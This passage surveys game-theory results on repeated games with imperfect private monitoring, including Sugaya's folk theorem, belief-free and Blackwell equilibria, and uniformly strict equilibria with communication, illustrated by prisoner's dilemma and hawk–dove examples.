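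Hörner and Olszewski (2006) proved a general folk theorem for almost perfect monitoring by dividing the game into blocks of periods. Each player has a generous and a harsh plan for every block, and both are optimal at its start whatever the others have seen. Within a block, players must consider what the others know, but errors are so rare that they can be almost certain of it. The firm that can punish only by closing therefore no longer has to be willing to close in every period. It only has to be indifferent between its two plans for the whole block, and these may rarely require it to close.

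### A general folk theorem

Sugaya combined these approaches in a folk theorem that requires neither accurate nor independent signals. If the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax has as many dimensions as there are players, sufficiently patient players can attain any payoff combination in its interior. The result holds for *generic* signal probabilities, meaning all but exceptional cases, if each player has at least twice as many possible signals as the total number of actions of all players. That is eight signals in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, although the proof needs only six. The theorem does not cover the examples above, which have only two signals. Sugaya (2022) published the two-player version under the same title.

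Correlated signals create a problem for long reviews. Suppose player 1 infers from their own signals that player 2 has probably counted more than 850 good signals. The penalty is then already zero, so player 2 can't reward player 1 further, and player 1 would rather defect. But defecting would reveal to player 2 what player 1 believes about the count. Player 2 could also learn from this how player 1 is counting player 2's own signals. Player 2 might then react, and player 1 would have to anticipate that reaction. Sugaya calls this the chain of learning.

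To break the chain in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, Sugaya divides each review phase into several rounds and adds a small extra penalty for the whole phase. This leaves room for unusually high counts within one round. If player 2's count is too high in a round, player 2 stops counting and imposes a fixed penalty in later rounds. Player 1 should cooperate while player 2 is counting and may defect afterwards, so player 2 sends a message at the end of each round about whether counting continues.

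Player 1 responds in one of two ways:

- If player 1's own signals suggest that the count was normal, player 1 usually ignores the message and cooperates, but obeys it with a small probability.
- If player 1's own signals suggest that the count may have been too high, player 1 always obeys the message.

Whenever player 1 obeys, they also adjust future rewards so that player 2 is indifferent among all actions for the rest of the phase. Player 2 therefore gains nothing from a false message. This adjustment is rare, so it reduces efficiency only slightly.

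The small probability of obeying keeps player 1 from learning the true status of the review from player 2's later actions. Because player 2 also receives messages and occasionally obeys them, and every message can be misunderstood, player 1 can attribute an unexpected action to a misunderstood message. Such a misunderstanding is much more likely than a wrong inference from a whole round of T periods. Ignoring constants, the probabilities are e^(−√T) and e^(−T), or about 0.00005 and 4 × 10^(−44) at T = 100. Player 1 therefore has almost no reason to revise the original inference.

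The players send these messages through their actions in the game, without a separate channel. Player 2 repeats one of two actions for about √T periods, and player 1 infers from the signals which action it was. In a round of 10,000 periods, a message takes only about 100, so it hardly affects average payoffs. Player 1 misunderstands it only after a very unusual run of signals. Because the two players' signals are correlated, player 2 has then probably seen an unusual run too. Player 2 responds by making player 1 indifferent among all later actions, so the misunderstanding gives player 1 no reason to change strategy.

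At the end of each phase, the players also use their actions to report how often they saw each signal after each of their own actions. The number of yes-or-no messages this requires grows only with the logarithm of T. The players use these reports to adjust future rewards slightly, so that strategies that were almost optimal become exactly optimal.

Sugaya's theorem establishes what players can achieve in the limit, but this construction would be of little use at ordinary discount factors. Each round lasts (1 − δ)^(−1/2) periods, which is about 7 at δ = 0.98 and 100 at δ = 0.9999. Arguments that rely on the law of large numbers are weak with only seven noisy signals. The limit on convergence speed with hidden signals also applies here, so under its assumptions, payoffs cannot approach a corner much faster than the square-root rate when signals are private.

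### Reasons to doubt equilibria built on indifference

In the belief-free equilibrium, a player who cooperates and sees a bad signal may become hostile, even though the signal is an error and doesn't help predict what the other player will do next. The player does this only because both actions are equally good. Wolitzky objects that if small random changes in taste affected the players' payoffs each period, those changes should determine which action a player takes, instead of an irrelevant past signal, much as small shocks determine the bonus in Fuchs's employment contracts. Economists do not yet fully understand when belief-free equilibria remain equilibria under such changes.

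As in Kandori and Obara's equilibrium, the indifference requires an exact discount factor. At δ = 0.98, the friendly player in the example becomes hostile after 1.05 percent of bad signals. At δ = 0.99, the player would have to do so after about 0.52 percent.

*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* explains why such equilibria cannot be Blackwell equilibria, whose strategies must work at every δ close enough to 1. Suppose a player is indifferent between two actions throughout a range of discount factors. The difference between the two payoffs has the form

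d₀ + δd₁ + δ²d₂ + …,

where d₀ is the difference today and the later terms are the expected differences in future periods. A series of this kind can equal zero throughout a range of δ only if every term is zero. The two actions must therefore give the same payoff today. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives 1 more than cooperating, so no player can be indifferent between them throughout such a range.

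When private signals are conditionally independent, cooperation depends on indifference, because players with strict incentives ignore signals that don't help predict the other player's next action. The paper uses this to prove that if signals also have full support, players in any Blackwell equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma always defect. Similarly, players must always play the unique one-shot equilibrium in a wider class of games, where they can be indifferent in current payoffs among the actions they use only if nobody randomizes.

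The requirement excludes much less when players have better information about one another:

| Monitoring in the prisoner's dilemma | Highest equal payoff in a Blackwell equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 2 |
| Noisy public signals, with a separate result for each partner | Close to 2 |
| One noisy public result, as in the example below | Close to 1 |
| Conditionally independent private signals with full support | 0 |

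Under perfect monitoring, the trigger strategy works for every δ ≥ 1/3, so it meets the requirement. In other games, players may have to randomize to hold someone to the minmax payoff, and under the requirement they can do so only if the actions they randomize between give them the same payoff in the current period. In one of the paper's examples, this raises the lowest payoff that the others can impose on a player from 1/2 to 3/4. The folk theorem still holds with the minmax adjusted in this way.

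With noisy public signals and no public coin, players in almost all games can randomize only when they play a one-shot equilibrium. A folk theorem still holds if the signals satisfy pairwise full rank at every combination of pure actions, along with a technical condition. It covers payoffs above a somewhat higher minimum, because players can no longer punish by randomizing outside a one-shot equilibrium.

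In the paper's example with one public result, the result is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.8 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Without randomizing, patient players can each get a payoff of almost 1. If each defects about 5 percent of the time, the signals become better evidence and the limit on each player's payoff rises to about 1.04. That small improvement depends on knowing the discount factor exactly, so the Blackwell requirement rules it out.

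The negative result for private signals does not extend to every game. The paper's counterexample has these payoffs:

| | Player 2 plays hawk | Player 2 plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays hawk** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays dove** | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each player's private signal is correct 90 percent of the time. In odd periods, both play dove and get 4. In even periods, a player plays hawk after a signal that the other played hawk, and otherwise plays hawk with probability 4/9. If both played dove in the odd period, each then plays hawk half the time overall. Hawk and dove then both give an expected payoff of 2.5 in the even period, so the players are willing to respond to their signals at any discount factor δ. A player who deviates to hawk in an odd period gains 1 but faces hawk about 94 percent of the time in the next period. This lowers the player's expected payoff in that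 period from 2.5 to about 1.17. The strategy is an equilibrium at every δ of at least 18/23, or about 0.78.

Conditional independence is also a special assumption. When signals are correlated, players can have a strict incentive to respond to what they see, and the paper leaves open how much the Blackwell requirement excludes under private monitoring in general.

### Strict incentives with communication

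Communication can remove the need to keep players indifferent between actions. In the equilibria that McLean and colleagues study, players publicly report their private signals in every period, and their strategies depend only on past reports. A player who chooses a different action, or sends a false report that affects future play, must lose at least a fixed amount η, measured in one-period payoffs. McLean and colleagues call these equilibria *uniformly strict* because the same minimum loss applies after every public history.

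Kandori and Matsushima made players indifferent about their reports. They also considered giving players strict incentives through a *scoring rule*, which rewards each report by how well it fits the other players' reports. McLean and colleagues point out that the strict incentive in the resulting folk theorem vanishes in the limit when a player receives only the minmax payoff. In their own theorem, the margin η stays fixed as δ approaches 1.

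The theorem covers nearly all feasible payoffs above the minmax that players can impose without randomizing. It places three kinds of conditions on the signals and payoffs:

- A deviation that the reports cannot reveal, or cannot distinguish from another player's deviation, must already cost the player at least η today.
- Each player must strictly prefer their own action by at least η both when they get their highest possible payoff and when the others hold them to the minmax. In the prisoner's dilemma this holds for any η up to 1, since defecting is better by 1 in both cases.
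- At these two points, the reports of the remaining players must be enough to deter everyone else from deviating. The player concerned already has a strict incentive from today's payoff and receives no further rewards or punishments, so that player's report must not affect anyone's future payoff.

If players can report everything they see, the conditions for identifying deviators are weaker than Kandori and Matsushima's, because these conditions use all players' reports together, while Kandori and Matsushima leave out the reports of the two players under suspicion.

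A fixed one-period margin η becomes a smaller share of a player's average payoff as players grow more patient. At δ = 0.98, a margin of 0.5 is worth 0.01 on average, and at δ = 0.999 it is worth 0.0005. McLean and colleagues show that if the margin is instead fixed in terms of average payoffs, no equilibrium satisfies it once δ is close enough to 1.

They also describe a folk theorem with a double limit, in which η approaches 0 as δ approaches 1. The signal probabilities stay fixed, unlike in the earlier double limits, where signals become less informative as players grow patient. When η can shrink, the signals can meet weaker conditions, since the players can then use everyone's reports when they hold a player to the minmax payoff. Each equilibrium before the limit still gives every player a strict incentive to act as planned and report honestly.
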